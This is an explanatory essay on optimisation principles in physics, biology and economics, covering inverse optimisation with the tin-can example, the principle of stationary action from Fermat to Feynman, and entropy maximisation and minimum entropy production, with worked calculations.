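# Optimisation principles in physics, biology and economics, and whether they can be recovered from data

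## What does it mean to say that nature optimises something?

An optimisation principle explains an outcome as the best one available according to some measure. Light passing from air into water bends at the surface, and the bent path is quicker than the straight one. Many biologists treat an animal's habits as the ones that leave it the most offspring, given the limits of its body and surroundings. Economists describe shoppers as buying the basket of goods they like best out of those they can afford. *Toward Building Science Discovery Machines* (Khalili and Bouchachia, 2021) adds that blood vessels branch in a way that keeps down the energy and time needed to supply cells, and that birds' migration routes balance energy gained against energy spent.

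In each of these cases a person had to think of the measure first. Khalili and Bouchachia wanted a machine to do that. They wrote that an algorithm built for the purpose would have to find "the optimization criteria and constraints" that describe the problem under study, but they left the algorithm itself to others. Programs that search for an equation to fit a set of measurements already existed in 2021. The proposed algorithm would go further, using only the outcomes to work out which quantity was maximised or minimised, and within what limits. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem because it works back from a solution to the problem it solves.

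The forward problem has a standard form. Ma, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *OptScientist*, write it as

maximise U(x, y) over y, subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 and T(x, y) = 0.

Here y stands for the decision variables, which are free to vary, though nothing need be making a decision. The context x holds the circumstances that the solver has to accept. U is the objective, the quantity to maximise. C and T are constraints that any possible outcome must meet, with T covering those that must hold exactly. For a shopper, x is the prices and the shopper's income, y is how much of each good the shopper buys, U is how much the shopper likes the result, and C is spending minus income, which must not exceed zero. Minimisation problems fit the same form, since minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative.

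### A tin can, worked forwards

Suppose a manufacturer wants a closed cylindrical can that holds a volume V and uses as little sheet metal as possible. The decision variables are the radius r and the height h. Two discs and one rolled-up rectangle make up the metal, so its area is

A = 2πr² + 2πrh,

and the constraint is πr²h = V. The constraint matters as much as the objective does. Without it the least metal is no can at all.

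Barrow (2017), in *Outer space*, solves the problem by using the constraint to get rid of h. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the same answer and one useful number besides. It joins objective and constraint into a single function, with an unknown number λ (the multiplier) in front of the constraint:

F = 2πr² + 2πrh − λ(πr²h − V).

At the best can, F must be stationary: small changes in r or h leave it unchanged to first order. That gives two equations. Varying h gives 2πr − λπr² = 0, so λ = 2/r. Varying r gives 4πr + 2πh − 2λπrh = 0, and putting in λ = 2/r turns this into 4πr + 2πh − 4πh = 0, or

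h = 2r.

For a given volume, the can that uses the least metal is as tall as it is wide. This shape is the only stationary point, and it must be a minimum rather than a maximum because very narrow and very flat cans both need enormous amounts of metal.

The multiplier is the rate at which the minimum area of metal rises as the required volume rises. A can of 400 cubic centimetres needs the least metal, about 300 square centimetres, when its radius r is about 4 cm. Its multiplier is 2/r, or about one half, so holding one more cubic centimetre takes about half a square centimetre more metal. Economists call this rate a shadow price.

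### The same can, worked backwards

Most cans in shops are taller than this. The calculus exercise *The shape of a can* gives the usual ratio h/r as anywhere from 2 to about 3.8. Perhaps can makers do not optimise, or perhaps they do, in which case we can ask what they are minimising.

Let the metal for the ends cost c₂ per unit area and the metal for the side c₁. The cost of a can is then 2πr²c₂ + 2πrhc₁, and the same steps as before give

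h/r = 2c₂/c₁.

If a can with h = 4r has the cheapest shape for its volume, its ends must cost twice as much per unit area as its side. This is a small inverse problem, in which we infer relative prices from an observed shape without measuring them. We can recover only the ratio of the prices, because doubling both does not change the best shape.

The inference has some support. David Pleacher asked the Carnation Company (1987) why its tins did not have the least-metal shape, and the company replied that pressure builds up inside a can during sterilising, so most cans have ends of substantially thicker metal than the side. But it also gave four other reasons: cans about as tall as they are wide take longer to sterilise than tall thin or short wide ones, wider cans generally leave more scrap, narrow cans pack better for shipping, and a production line switches faster between cans that differ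 only in height.

That last reason is a bigger problem than it looks, because if a factory uses one diameter for all its products, the volume fixes the height and only one can is possible. That can is then optimal under any objective, so its shape is not evidence for any particular one.

Scrap can also raise the best ratio of height to radius, as thicker ends do. When the maker cuts each disc from a square of sheet and throws away the corners, *The shape of a can* gives a best ratio of 8/π, or about 2.55, with metal of the same thickness throughout. Cutting the discs from hexagons wastes less metal and lowers the ratio to about 2.21. When the cost of joining the seams is included, the ratio rises towards 2π, about 6.28, as joining becomes more expensive relative to metal. For a can of 3 cm radius, it reaches 4 when a centimetre of seam costs as much as about 7.4 square centimetres of sheet.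 A can with h = 4r therefore fits both an explanation in which the ends cost twice as much and one in which the ends cost the same but the seams are expensive.

Variation in the context x, here the size of the can, would help to choose between these explanations, but more cans of the same shape and size would not. If only the price of the metal matters, the best ratio of height to radius is 4 at every size. If seams explain the shape, then at the same seam cost a can of 10 cm radius should be only about three radii tall, because area grows faster than seam length as a can gets bigger.

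Sometimes even that is not enough, if one looks only at shape. Barrow invites the reader to reverse the problem and find the greatest volume that a fixed area of metal can enclose. With A fixed, the volume is Ar/2 − πr³, which is largest when A = 6πr², and that again gives h = 2r. With unequal prices, both problems still give h/r = 2c₂/c₁, so nobody can tell from the proportions which quantity the maker held fixed and which the maker optimised. One could tell from the can's size if prices changed. If end metal became more expensive, a maker who must fill a fixed volume would pay more per can, while a maker with a fixed budget would sell a smaller one. Every science that reasons this way faces the same difficulty, that one behaviour fits many objectives.

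### What the word "optimises" covers

The can maker discussed so far is a person who can compare costs, which light cannot do. The word "optimises" means different things in different sciences.

In physics, to say that nature optimises something is to give a mathematical description. The principle of least action, for example, picks out the motion of a body by a property of its whole path from start to finish, which can sound as if the body knew where it was going. The philosophical essay *Between Laws and Models* gives a good reason not to read it that way. Mathematicians can derive the Euler–Lagrange equations from the principle, and these differential equations describe the motion from moment to moment in terms of ordinary causes. In the cases the essay considers, they are equivalent to the principle. The physics therefore does not need talk of goals, though this does not show that such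 talk is false. Despite the word "least", principles of this kind usually require only that a quantity be stationary, not that it be a minimum.

In biology there is a real process behind the word "optimises". Some traits lead organisms to leave more offspring, and those traits spread over generations, so the survivors may look designed. The philosopher Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, describes how ecologists model an organism as if it were a rational agent trying to maximise its fitness (roughly, its reproductive success). They assume that selection tends to bring populations to a state where organisms do about as well as their options allow, not that organisms reason. Ecology textbooks often take this assumption for granted, but most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify it in general. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under stated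 conditions, and then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

In economics, "optimise" refers to choice, which may be deliberate, as when a firm calculates which can is cheapest to make. But economists often claim only that people and firms act as if they had calculated. The usual comparison is with an expert billiards player, who cannot write down the equations of mechanics but makes the shots one would calculate from them. For firms, something close to selection can justify this claim, because those that waste metal year after year tend to run out of money, whatever their managers intended.

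These differences show when conditions change. If the price of the metal in can ends doubled, an engineer could redesign the can within weeks. An industry that had arrived at its cans through the failure of wasteful firms might take years, and until then its cans would be optimal for the old prices. A law of physics has no such lag. The same formula can describe all these cases while conditions are stable, so a good fit under stable conditions is weak evidence about what produced it.

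In *The quest for optimality*, Schoemaker (1991) asked a panel of commentators whether optimality is an organising principle of nature, a loose set of scientific techniques, a norm for rational choice, a metaphysical way of looking at the world, or something else. Schoemaker worried that the idea is extremely flexible. Someone who is free to adjust the objective after seeing the data can nearly always find one that fits, and may then mistake a successful prediction for an explanation. The can with five different justifications for its height is an example.

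### Predicting outcomes, estimating parameters, finding the form

"Recovering" an optimisation principle from data can mean any of three jobs, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest task is to predict outcomes. Someone who measures a shelf of cans and finds h = 4r can predict that the next can with a radius of 3 cm will be 12 cm tall, without knowing anything about cost. It is harder to estimate the parameters of an objective whose formula is already known, as when h = 4r is used to infer the cost ratio c₂/c₁ = 2. The hardest task is to find the form of the objective itself, which means discovering from measurements that the maker minimises cost, that the can must hold a given volume, and whether seams and scrap count towards the cost.

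The extra work is useful when circumstances change. If end metal becomes a quarter cheaper, the bare rule h = 4r still predicts h = 4r, the formula with two metal prices predicts h = 3r, and the formula with hexagons and expensive seams, which fitted the original can exactly as well, predicts about 3.7r. Only one of these predictions can be right, and estimating the parameters carefully cannot make up for starting from the wrong formula.

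The field of inverse optimisation deals with estimation. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey, defines the field's goal as finding parameters of a "forward" model that make a set of observed decisions exactly or approximately optimal. The unknown parameters may be in the objective, the constraints or both. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) distinguishes two standards for an estimate. An estimate is risk consistent if, as data accumulate, its predictions become as good as any that the chosen family of models can make. It is estimation consistent if it converges to the true parameter values, which makes sense only when the chosen model is the true one. Estimation consistency generally implies risk consistency.

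A household thermostat is an example of inferring an objective from observed decisions. The decision is the air conditioner's setting, and the context is the outside temperature. One unknown parameter sets the resident's preferred temperature relative to the weather, and another sets how much comfort the resident will give up to save energy. A power company can forecast demand with good predictions alone, but to design a bonus for turning the cooling down it needs to know the trade-off itself. Collecting more data does not guarantee an accurate estimate of it, since Aswani and colleagues proved that two earlier methods for noisy data converge to wrong parameter values however many observations they receive.

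Correct predictions do not imply correct parameters either. *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (2022) tested its method on simulated decision-makers with known parameters and different tolerances for risk. In two of three cases the estimated parameters differed from the true ones, yet they always led to the same decisions, both in price scenarios the method had seen and in new ones. Someone who saw only the decisions could not have known that the method was wrong about what those decision-makers cared about.

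Ma and colleagues take on the hardest task, asking whether a program can recover a compact formula for the objective and the constraints with no form supplied in advance. The program works from outcomes that may be exact optima or noisy approximations to them. Earlier work, they note, has generally assumed the functional form of the problem and fitted the rest, as the can calculation did when it assumed that cost was the price of the ends plus the price of the side. They count a recovered law as successful if it reproduces the "observable implications" of the true one. This standard is sensible but weaker than finding the truth. If the data contain only the proportions of cans, "least metal for a given volume" and "most volume for a given metal" both meet it.

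## Does nature really take the path of least action?

### Light and least time

The French mathematician Pierre de Fermat proposed that light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. QuarkNet (2025) quotes the reason he gave in 1657, that "Nature always acts by the easiest means". The law of refraction, which relates the direction of light in air to its direction in water, follows from this principle in a few lines.

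Suppose a lamp hangs at height a above a pond, and a fish swims at depth b, a horizontal distance d away. As the lecture notes in University of Virginia's *Fermat's Principle of Least Time* point out, any bend within the air or within the water only adds time. The ray therefore has two straight pieces, and only the point where it enters the water can vary. If that point lies a distance x from the spot directly under the lamp, and light travels at speed v₁ in air and v₂ in water, the journey takes

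t(x) = √(a² + x²)/v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²)/v₂.

At the minimum the slope of t is zero, so

x/(v₁√(a² + x²)) = (d − x)/(v₂√(b² + (d − x)²)).

Dividing x by the length of the piece in air gives the sine of the angle α between that piece and the vertical. The right-hand side contains the sine of the corresponding angle β in the water. So

sin α / sin β = v₁/v₂.

Light travels about three quarters as fast in water as in air, so a ray that arrives at 45° continues at about 32°.

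Minimising a different quantity gives the same bend. Veldman's *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (2023) describes how Pierre Maupertuis, a French mathematician of the next century, accepted Newton's view that light consists of particles that speed up in denser materials. On that view least time bends the ray the wrong way, so Maupertuis replaced time with the action, ∫mv ds, which is mass times speed times distance, added up along the path. Minimising it gives v₁ sin α = v₂ sin β, which inverts the ratio of speeds. Light that goes a third faster in water and minimises Maupertuis's action bends exactly as much as light that goes a quarter slower and minimises time. As with the proportions of a can, nobody could have chosen between the two objectives from the paths alone. The French physicists Fizeau and Foucault settled the matter two centuries after Fermat by measuring the speed of light in air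 and in other substances, and QuarkNet reports that the result favoured Fermat.

### From Maupertuis to Hamilton

Maupertuis presented the principle in 1744 and soon claimed that it governed all of mechanics. Leonhard Euler, working independently and probably earlier, published an equivalent principle for a moving particle the same year. Joseph-Louis Lagrange generalised their work, and William Rowan Hamilton gave the principle its usual modern form in the 1830s.

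*When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) explains that Maupertuis's principle compares paths between the same two places that have the same total energy, however long they take, while Hamilton's compares those that take the same time, whatever their energy. Energy conservation alone would not determine the motion. *Variational mechanics in one and two dimensions* (Hanc, Taylor and Tuleja, 2005) notes that a particle on a line could reverse direction at will without violating it, and uses Maupertuis's action to rule out such reversals.

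Hamilton's action is kinetic energy T minus potential energy V, added up over the time of the journey:

S = ∫ L dt, with L = T − V.

The function L is the Lagrangian. Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it two seconds later. The ball rises 4.9 metres, and its action is about −32 joule-seconds. An imaginary flight of the same shape that reached half that height in two seconds would have an action of about −24. One that reached twice the height would have an action of zero, as would a ball that never left the hand. Richard Feynman described the trade-off in *A special lecture* (1963). Gaining height early lowers the average of T − V because V is large up there, but going too high in a fixed time takes too much speed, which raises T.

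### Deriving the equation of motion

To find the true path in general, call it x(t) and compare it with a nearby path x(t) + εη(t). Here ε is a small number, and η is any smooth function that is zero at the start and at the finish, because all the paths have the same end points. Writing a dot for the rate of change over time, the velocity goes from ẋ to ẋ + εη̇. To first order in ε, the action changes by

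δS = ε ∫ [(∂L/∂x) η + (∂L/∂ẋ) η̇] dt.

Integrating the second term by parts moves the time derivative off η. The step also produces the quantity (∂L/∂ẋ)η at the two ends, where η is zero, so this drops out and leaves

δS = ε ∫ [∂L/∂x − d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ)] η dt.

If the true path makes the action stationary, this must be zero for every allowed η. Choose an η that is zero except for a brief blip around one moment. The integral can then vanish only if the square bracket is zero at that moment, and the blip could have come at any time. So at every moment

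d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) = ∂L/∂x.

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation. For a particle with L = ½mẋ² − V(x), the left side is mass times acceleration and the right side is the force, −V′(x), so the equation is Newton's law, F = ma. The steps also work in reverse, so any path that obeys Newton's law under such a force has a stationary action.

### Minimum or saddle point

The derivation used only first-order changes, and these are zero at a maximum or a saddle point as well as at a minimum. The second-order change decides which it is. For L = ½mẋ² − V(x) it is

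½ε² ∫ (mη̇² − V″η²) dt,

where V″ measures how the slope of the potential energy changes with position. For the thrown ball, V″ is zero, the integrand cannot be negative, and the true path really does have the least action.

A weight on a spring behaves differently. Its potential energy is ½kx², so V″ is the spring's stiffness k, and the second-order change is the whole change, since there are no higher terms. Follow the weight for a time τ and vary its path by a single hump of a sine wave, η = sin(πt/τ), which is zero at both ends. Over the interval, the squares of the sine and of the cosine both average one half. If P is the period of a full oscillation, so that k/m = (2π/P)², the action changes by

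S − S₀ = (ε²mτ/4) [(π/τ)² − (2π/P)²].

The bracket is positive when τ is less than P/2, zero when τ equals P/2, and negative when τ is greater than P/2. So beyond half a period, some nearby paths have less action than the true path.

Other nearby paths still have more action than the true path. A wave with n humps replaces (π/τ)² in the bracket by (nπ/τ)², which grows without limit as n increases. For a spring with a period of two seconds, followed for one and a half seconds, adding a one-hump wave to the true path lowers the action and adding a two-hump wave raises it, so the true path is a saddle point. Every allowed variation is a sum of such waves, and each wave contributes separately to the change in action. For intervals shorter than half a period, every wave raises the action, so the true path is a minimum.

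The true motion can have much more action than an alternative. Kassner (2018), in *The principle of stationary action*, compares an oscillator's true motion with motion at constant velocity between the same end points. After an eighth of a period, the true motion has slightly less action, 3.14 against 3.18 in the same units. After one and an eighth periods, the true motion still has an action of 3.14, but the constant-velocity motion has −6.96. The spring swings just as steadily after its action stops being a minimum, so Kassner concludes that the minimum has nothing to do with stability.

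Gray and Taylor prove the general result for a particle moving in one dimension. The action is always a minimum over a short enough stretch, but over long stretches it is a saddle point in most potentials that do not change with time. The change happens at an event they call the kinetic focus. If a second identical particle leaves the same place at the same moment with a slightly different velocity, the point where the two first meet again approaches the kinetic focus as the difference in velocity shrinks to zero. The kinetic focus comes after exactly half a period for the spring, and after about 0.65 of a half-period for a particle whose potential energy grows as the fourth power of distance. For a star oscillating through the plane of a galaxy, which they treat as a thin sheet, it comes after four thirds of a half-period. Where V″ is never positive, as for the ball, the two particles never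 meet again and the action is always a minimum.

Gray and Taylor compare this with lines on a globe. An arc of a great circle from the north pole is the shortest route to any point it reaches before the south pole. If the arc continues past the south pole, sliding the whole line sideways shortens it, though small local kinks still lengthen it.

The action is never a true maximum for Lagrangians of this kind, because adding tiny, very rapid wiggles to any path greatly increases the kinetic energy and hardly changes the potential energy. Lagrange got this wrong, and Gray and Taylor admit to having made the same mistake in earlier work.

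Fermat's principle needs the same correction. Suppose a lamp and an eye lie on a diameter of a circular mirror with a radius of one metre, on opposite sides of the centre and half a metre from it. Light can reach the eye by bouncing off a point on the mirror equidistant from both, travelling 2.24 metres. A path that bounced 45° further round the mirror would be only 2.14 metres long, but light does not take it. The real path is longer than neighbouring paths with a single bounce, but shorter than the same path with wiggles added.

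### Why the action is stationary

Quantum mechanics explains why a particle's path has this property, which classical mechanics does not. Feynman worked out the explanation in his 1942 Princeton doctoral thesis, published as Feynman (2005). The probability that a particle goes from one point to another in a given time depends on every conceivable path between them. Each path contributes a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow of fixed length. The arrow points at an angle S/ħ, where S is the action of that path and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Adding the arrows head to tail gives a final arrow, and the probability is proportional to the square of its length.

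For a ball, S is enormous compared with ħ, so a slight change of path usually rotates the arrow a huge number of times. Neighbouring arrows then point in all directions and cancel. Near a path whose action is stationary, however, the action barely changes from one path to the next, so the arrows point nearly the same way and their sum is large.

For the thrown ball, this region is extremely narrow. Stretching the height of its flight by a fraction δ raises the action by about 32δ² joule-seconds, and the increase reaches ħ when the peak has moved less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. For an electron on the same two-second flight, with no other forces acting, the corresponding distance is about nine millimetres, and at that scale it no longer makes sense to speak of a single path.

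This account explains why saddle points work as well as minima. Each path contributes an arrow of the same length, so a path with a small action has no advantage over one with a large action. The result depends only on whether the arrows of nearby paths point in nearly the same direction. The same account applies to light. *Path Integrals* (2021) treats refraction as the change of speed along the path whose action is least with respect to the point of entry. If an obstacle blocks the neighbouring paths, too few arrows remain to cancel one another, and the light spreads out. This spreading, called diffraction, does not follow from a rule of least time alone.

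### Relativity, fields and friction

The principle applies far beyond balls and springs, but only because physicists change the Lagrangian. For a free particle moving close to the speed of light c, the action is

S = −mc² ∫ √(1 − v²/c²) dt.

The integral is the time that passes on a clock carried by the particle. Minimising S therefore maximises this time, and physicists who leave out the minus sign have a principle of greatest action for the same motion. The Lagrangian is also not always T − V. Kassner shows that T − V gives the wrong force for a charged particle in a magnetic field, and that adding a velocity-dependent term corrects it.

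In field theory, one varies a quantity spread over space, such as an electric potential, instead of a particle's path. Feynman's lecture gives a static example. The true potential between two charged conductors minimises the energy of the electric field, so one can guess a potential and improve it by lowering the energy. For one cylinder inside another of twice the radius, a guess with a single adjustable number gives a capacitance of 1.444 in convenient units, against an exact value of 1.4427. The estimate is close because near a minimum a small error in the potential causes only a second-order error in the energy. General relativity also has an action, from which Einstein's equations for gravity follow.

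Feynman said that one has to find the right action "by some kind of trial and error", just as one has to find the laws of motion. Physicists often narrow the choice by requiring that the action respect certain symmetries. We therefore can't predict anything from the claim that nature makes the action stationary until someone chooses a Lagrangian, and more than one Lagrangian can describe the same motion.

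Even with that freedom, friction is hard to derive from the principle. *An Action Principle for Action-dependent Lagrangians* (2018) describes a 1931 proof by the mathematician Bauer that the usual principle cannot produce a friction term proportional to velocity, as in mẍ = −kx − γẋ. The proof applies to the equation exactly as written, with constant coefficients. Multiplying the spring's Lagrangian by e^(γt/m) gives the equation multiplied by that factor, which describes the same motion. But the new Lagrangian changes with time, even though the spring and the friction do not.

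Feynman argued that friction only appears because we ignore the countless molecules that carry the energy away, and that the fundamental laws underneath do have an action. This is true, but it does not help someone who measures only the weight on the spring. The 2018 paper lets the Lagrangian at each moment depend on the action accumulated so far. Subtracting a constant multiple of that action from T − V then gives exactly the missing friction term. *The classical mechanics of non-conservative systems* (2012) traces the problem to an often overlooked feature of Hamilton's principle, which is that it fixes the final position in advance. A physicist usually knows the starting position and velocity and wants to find out where the object ends up, so the paper reformulates the principle to fix only the starting data. *Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* (2025) also argues, against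 the common view, that this kind of mechanics can include friction if the action principle is suitably changed. All these proposals except Feynman's alter the principle, so they do not show that a weight slowed by friction obeys the original one.

### Does the principle imply a purpose?

Maupertuis called the action "the true expense of Nature" and believed that a wise Creator had arranged for nature to use as little of it as possible. Veldman argues that this idea failed mainly because nobody could turn it into consistent mathematics. Historians have usually attributed its failure to general philosophical arguments against purposes in nature, or to Voltaire's satires of Maupertuis.

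Veldman finds three requirements in Maupertuis's idea: the action had to behave like a budget, nature had to minimise it, and the rule had to cover every physical process. A budget needs a meaningful zero and a difference between spending and receiving, but Euler found that changing the action's sign or adding a constant to it made no difference. D'Alembert and d'Arcy pointed out in the 1750s that minimisation failed for curved mirrors like the one above. The rule also didn't cover every process, because a balanced lever has no path and so no action, and the unknown in a collision is how fast the bodies move afterwards. Maupertuis handled these cases by minimising two other quantities, which he also called action.

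Euler tried to prove that the versions were equivalent, at least for rest and motion. One step of the proof assumed that nature intends to be sparing, but the result had the opposite sign, and Euler wrote that the difference between a maximum and a minimum did not matter in nature. Veldman reads this as a contradiction that led Euler to drop the idea. The evidence that Euler changed his mind is mostly his silence, since he stopped defending the idea after 1753 but never withdrew it in print. D'Alembert's 1754 entry in the *Encyclopédie* is better evidence for Veldman's case, because it lists objections of this same mathematical kind. Lagrange later called the principle "a simple result of the laws of Mechanics".

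Philosophers still disagree about whether anything purposive survives in the modern version. Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in a 2018 book that Feynman's derivation removes the last appeal to final causes, which explain an event by the end it serves. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, is unconvinced. He objects that the classical principle follows exactly only if ħ is zero, which it is not, and that agreement between two theories in the classical domain does not show which explains the other. He adds that the arrows do not describe causes either. They belong to paths through an abstract space of possible arrangements of the system, and nobody has shown that they interfere as ripples on a pond do.

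The second objection is the weakest, because the two theories agree only in the classical domain. Outside it, the sum over paths correctly predicts diffraction and the classical principle does not, which is a good reason to think the quantum theory explains the classical one rather than the reverse. Glick's point about causes is stronger. Feynman's sum does count against Maupertuis, since no path gets extra weight for having little action, but it does not replace purpose with an ordinary mechanism.

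Glick himself proposes that the principle explains as a constraint, much as the conservation of energy does. Conservation limits what a pendulum can do, even though the pendulum doesn't aim to conserve energy, and it would probably still hold if the laws of force were somewhat different. Glick argues that the action principle is similarly robust, and cites the physicist Max Planck, who was impressed that it survived relativity. Some of that robustness is easy to achieve, because physicists were free to write down a new Lagrangian for relativity. But Bauer's theorem shows that this freedom has limits, so the principle does rule some things out.

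Glick also points out that the end of the path is not a goal. In the refraction problem, the fish's position was specified in advance. Light that left the lamp at a slightly different angle would have missed the fish and reached another point by a path that satisfies the same principle.

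## Do heat and matter settle at the extreme of some quantity?

A cup of tea cools until it reaches the temperature of the air around it, and nobody has seen the reverse. The action principle does not explain why this happens in only one direction, since the molecules' motions would satisfy it equally well if time ran backwards. Physicists explain the direction with another quantity, entropy, whose extreme is a true maximum.

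### Entropy and free energy

Entropy reflects how many microscopic arrangements of a body's molecules fit what we can measure about it, such as its energy and volume. If there are W arrangements and all are equally likely, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from fluctuations too small to notice in large systems. *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021) notes that the law implies such a system evolves towards its maximum entropy.

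A body at temperature T that takes in heat Q gains entropy Q/T. When 100 joules pass from tea at 350 K to air at 290 K, the tea loses 0.286 joules per kelvin of entropy and the air gains 0.345, so the total rises by 0.059. The flow stops when the temperatures are equal, because moving a little more heat either way would leave the total entropy unchanged to first order. Equilibrium is therefore the state with the most total entropy for a fixed total energy.

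Most things are not isolated. Suppose a system of fixed volume exchanges heat with surroundings so large that their temperature T never changes. If the system's energy rises by ΔE, the surroundings have supplied that heat and lost entropy ΔE/T. The total entropy therefore changes by

ΔS − ΔE/T = −ΔF/T, where F = E − TS.

At constant temperature, the total entropy rises exactly when the free energy F falls, so a system settles where F is smallest. This restates the second law, with the change in the surroundings' entropy expressed in terms of the system's own properties.

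Ice shows the trade-off between energy and entropy. Melting a gram takes about 334 joules and raises its entropy by about 1.22 joules per kelvin. At 10 °C, TΔS is about 346 joules, so melting lowers the free energy by 12 joules and the ice melts. At −10 °C, TΔS is only about 322 joules, melting would raise the free energy by 12 joules, and the ice stays frozen. (Both figures ignore the small change in latent heat with temperature.)

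A system may take a very long time to reach its minimum free energy. Diamond has more free energy than graphite at room temperature and pressure, yet diamonds last because their atoms would have to pass through arrangements with much higher energy to become graphite.

### The Gibbs distribution

For a single molecule, "settling" means that it spends a steady share of its time in each of its possible states. Call the share pᵢ for a state with energy Eᵢ. When the states are not equally likely, entropy becomes S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. We want the shares that maximise it for a given average energy Ē. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, sets the problem up with Lagrange multipliers, as for the can. With one multiplier for each constraint, the function to make stationary is

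−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) − β(Σ pᵢEᵢ − Ē).

Varying one pᵢ gives −ln pᵢ − 1 − α − βEᵢ = 0, so

pᵢ = e^(−βEᵢ)/Z, with Z = Σ e^(−βEᵢ).

This is the Gibbs, or Boltzmann, distribution. The second derivative, −1/pᵢ, is always negative, so the stationary point is a maximum. The multiplier β is a shadow price, the rate at which the maximum entropy (in units of k) rises with average energy. In thermodynamics, entropy rises with energy at the rate 1/T, so β = 1/kT.

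If a molecule has two shapes whose energies differ by 4.55 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the gap is 1.10kT at 300 K, and the molecule spends e^(−1.10), or one third, as much time in the high-energy shape as in the low-energy one. It therefore spends 75% of its time in the low-energy shape and 25% in the other. At 600 K the shares are 63% and 37%. The 75:25 split also minimises the free energy F at 300 K. Measured from the energy of the low-energy shape, F is zero if the molecule never leaves that shape, −0.144kT if it splits its time equally, and −0.288kT at 75:25.

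### From frequencies back to energies

Dividing one Gibbs probability by another removes Z and leaves

E₂ − E₁ = kT ln(p₁/p₂).

A 3:1 ratio implies that the energy gap between the two states is 1.10kT. The gap in joules can't be inferred without knowing the temperature, because a gap of 4.55 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and a gap twice as large at 600 K produce the same ratio. This ambiguity matters as soon as the temperature changes. No amount of data can fix the two energies themselves either, because adding a constant to both multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels. This is harmless, since it changes no prediction.

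Sampling error is small for common states and large for rare ones. If the 3:1 ratio comes from 100 independent observations, the standard error of its logarithm is about 0.23, so the energy gap is 1.10 ± 0.23 kT. With 10,000 observations, the error falls to about 0.023 kT. If one shape never appears, the data give only a lower limit on its energy.

Any list of non-zero frequencies fits a Gibbs distribution perfectly if one sets Eᵢ = −kT ln pᵢ, so a single set of frequencies cannot test the principle. It can also mislead where the principle holds. Suppose the instrument records three shapes of equal energy as one. That group will appear three times as often as a fourth shape of the same energy, which could be mistaken for an energy gap. Heating the sample would distinguish the two explanations. If the absolute temperature doubles, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.73 if it comes from an energy gap,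 but stays at 3 if it comes from three lumped shapes. Economists also use the Gibbs formula to model noisy human choice, but there they have no thermometer to measure the temperature.

### A law about molecules or a rule for guessing?

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) that the derivation above is really about inference, not physics. He treated maximum entropy as a rule for reasoning from partial knowledge, in which one adopts the distribution that fits that knowledge and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. On this view, the usual rules of statistical mechanics hold "independently of any physical argument" and give the best available estimates, whether or not they agree with experiment.

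If we know only that a loaded die's throws average 4.5, rather than a fair die's 3.5, the maximum-entropy probabilities rise from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six. These probabilities are our guess, and the die itself doesn't maximise anything. A die that shows only threes and sixes, equally often, also averages 4.5, and a short record of its throws would show that the guess was wrong.

On the physical reading, the Gibbs distribution is a claim about molecules, and it could be false. If a molecule takes energy E from its surroundings, the surroundings lose entropy E/T, and the number of arrangements open to them is multiplied by e^(−E/kT). If all arrangements of the molecule and its surroundings with the same total energy are equally likely, the probability of finding the molecule in a given state of energy E is proportional to that factor. The formula is the same, but it now depends on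 this physical assumption and on the system having had time to explore its states.

Jaynes's rule leaves open which facts to use as constraints. Average energy works for molecules for a physical reason, which is that energy is conserved and passes between them and their surroundings. Dewar, in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, defends the rule by arguing that a failed prediction is informative because it reveals a missing constraint. That is a sensible way to do research, but it doesn't test the rule, since one can always rescue the rule by adding a constraint. Schoemaker made the same complaint about optimality in general. Jaynes's argument explains why the Gibbs distribution is a reasonable guess, but we need the physical argument to explain why that guess is so often right.

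### Minimum entropy production

A metal bar with one end in boiling water and the other in ice reaches a steady state, not equilibrium. Its temperatures stop changing, but heat keeps flowing through it and producing entropy, which the bar passes on to its surroundings. Many people have looked for a quantity that is maximised or minimised in such steady states, as entropy is maximised when an isolated system reaches equilibrium.

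In 1947 the chemist Ilya Prigogine proved that some steady states minimise the rate of entropy production. Ray and Boyd (2025) set out the argument in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*. The rate is the sum of each flow multiplied by the force that drives it, σ = Σ JᵢXᵢ. If each flow is a linear function of the forces, Jᵢ = Σ LᵢⱼXⱼ, then σ = Σ LᵢⱼXᵢXⱼ. The argument also assumes that the coefficients are constant and that Lᵢⱼ = Lⱼᵢ, a symmetry that the physicist Lars Onsager had established near equilibrium. When some forces are held fixed and another, Xₘ, is free to vary, the derivative of σ with respect to Xₘ is 2Jₘ. So σ is smallest when the flow belonging to each free force is zero, which in Prigogine's setting is the steady state.

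Two resistors in series with a battery illustrate the principle of minimum entropy production. Suppose the battery supplies 12 volts, the resistors are 2 and 4 ohms, and the voltage across the 2-ohm resistor is U. Together they produce heat at the rate U²/2 + (12 − U)²/4 watts. If both are at the same temperature, entropy production is proportional to this rate, so both quantities are lowest at U = 4 volts. There the heat is 24 watts and the same current, 2 amperes, flows through both resistors. At 6 volts the heat would be 27 watts, and the two currents would differ.

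If the second resistor is at twice the absolute temperature of the first, the same amount of heat produces half as much entropy there. The minimum of entropy production moves to 2.4 volts, where twice as much current would leave the junction as enters it. The real voltage is still 4 volts if the resistances have not changed. Jaynes raised this objection in 1980.

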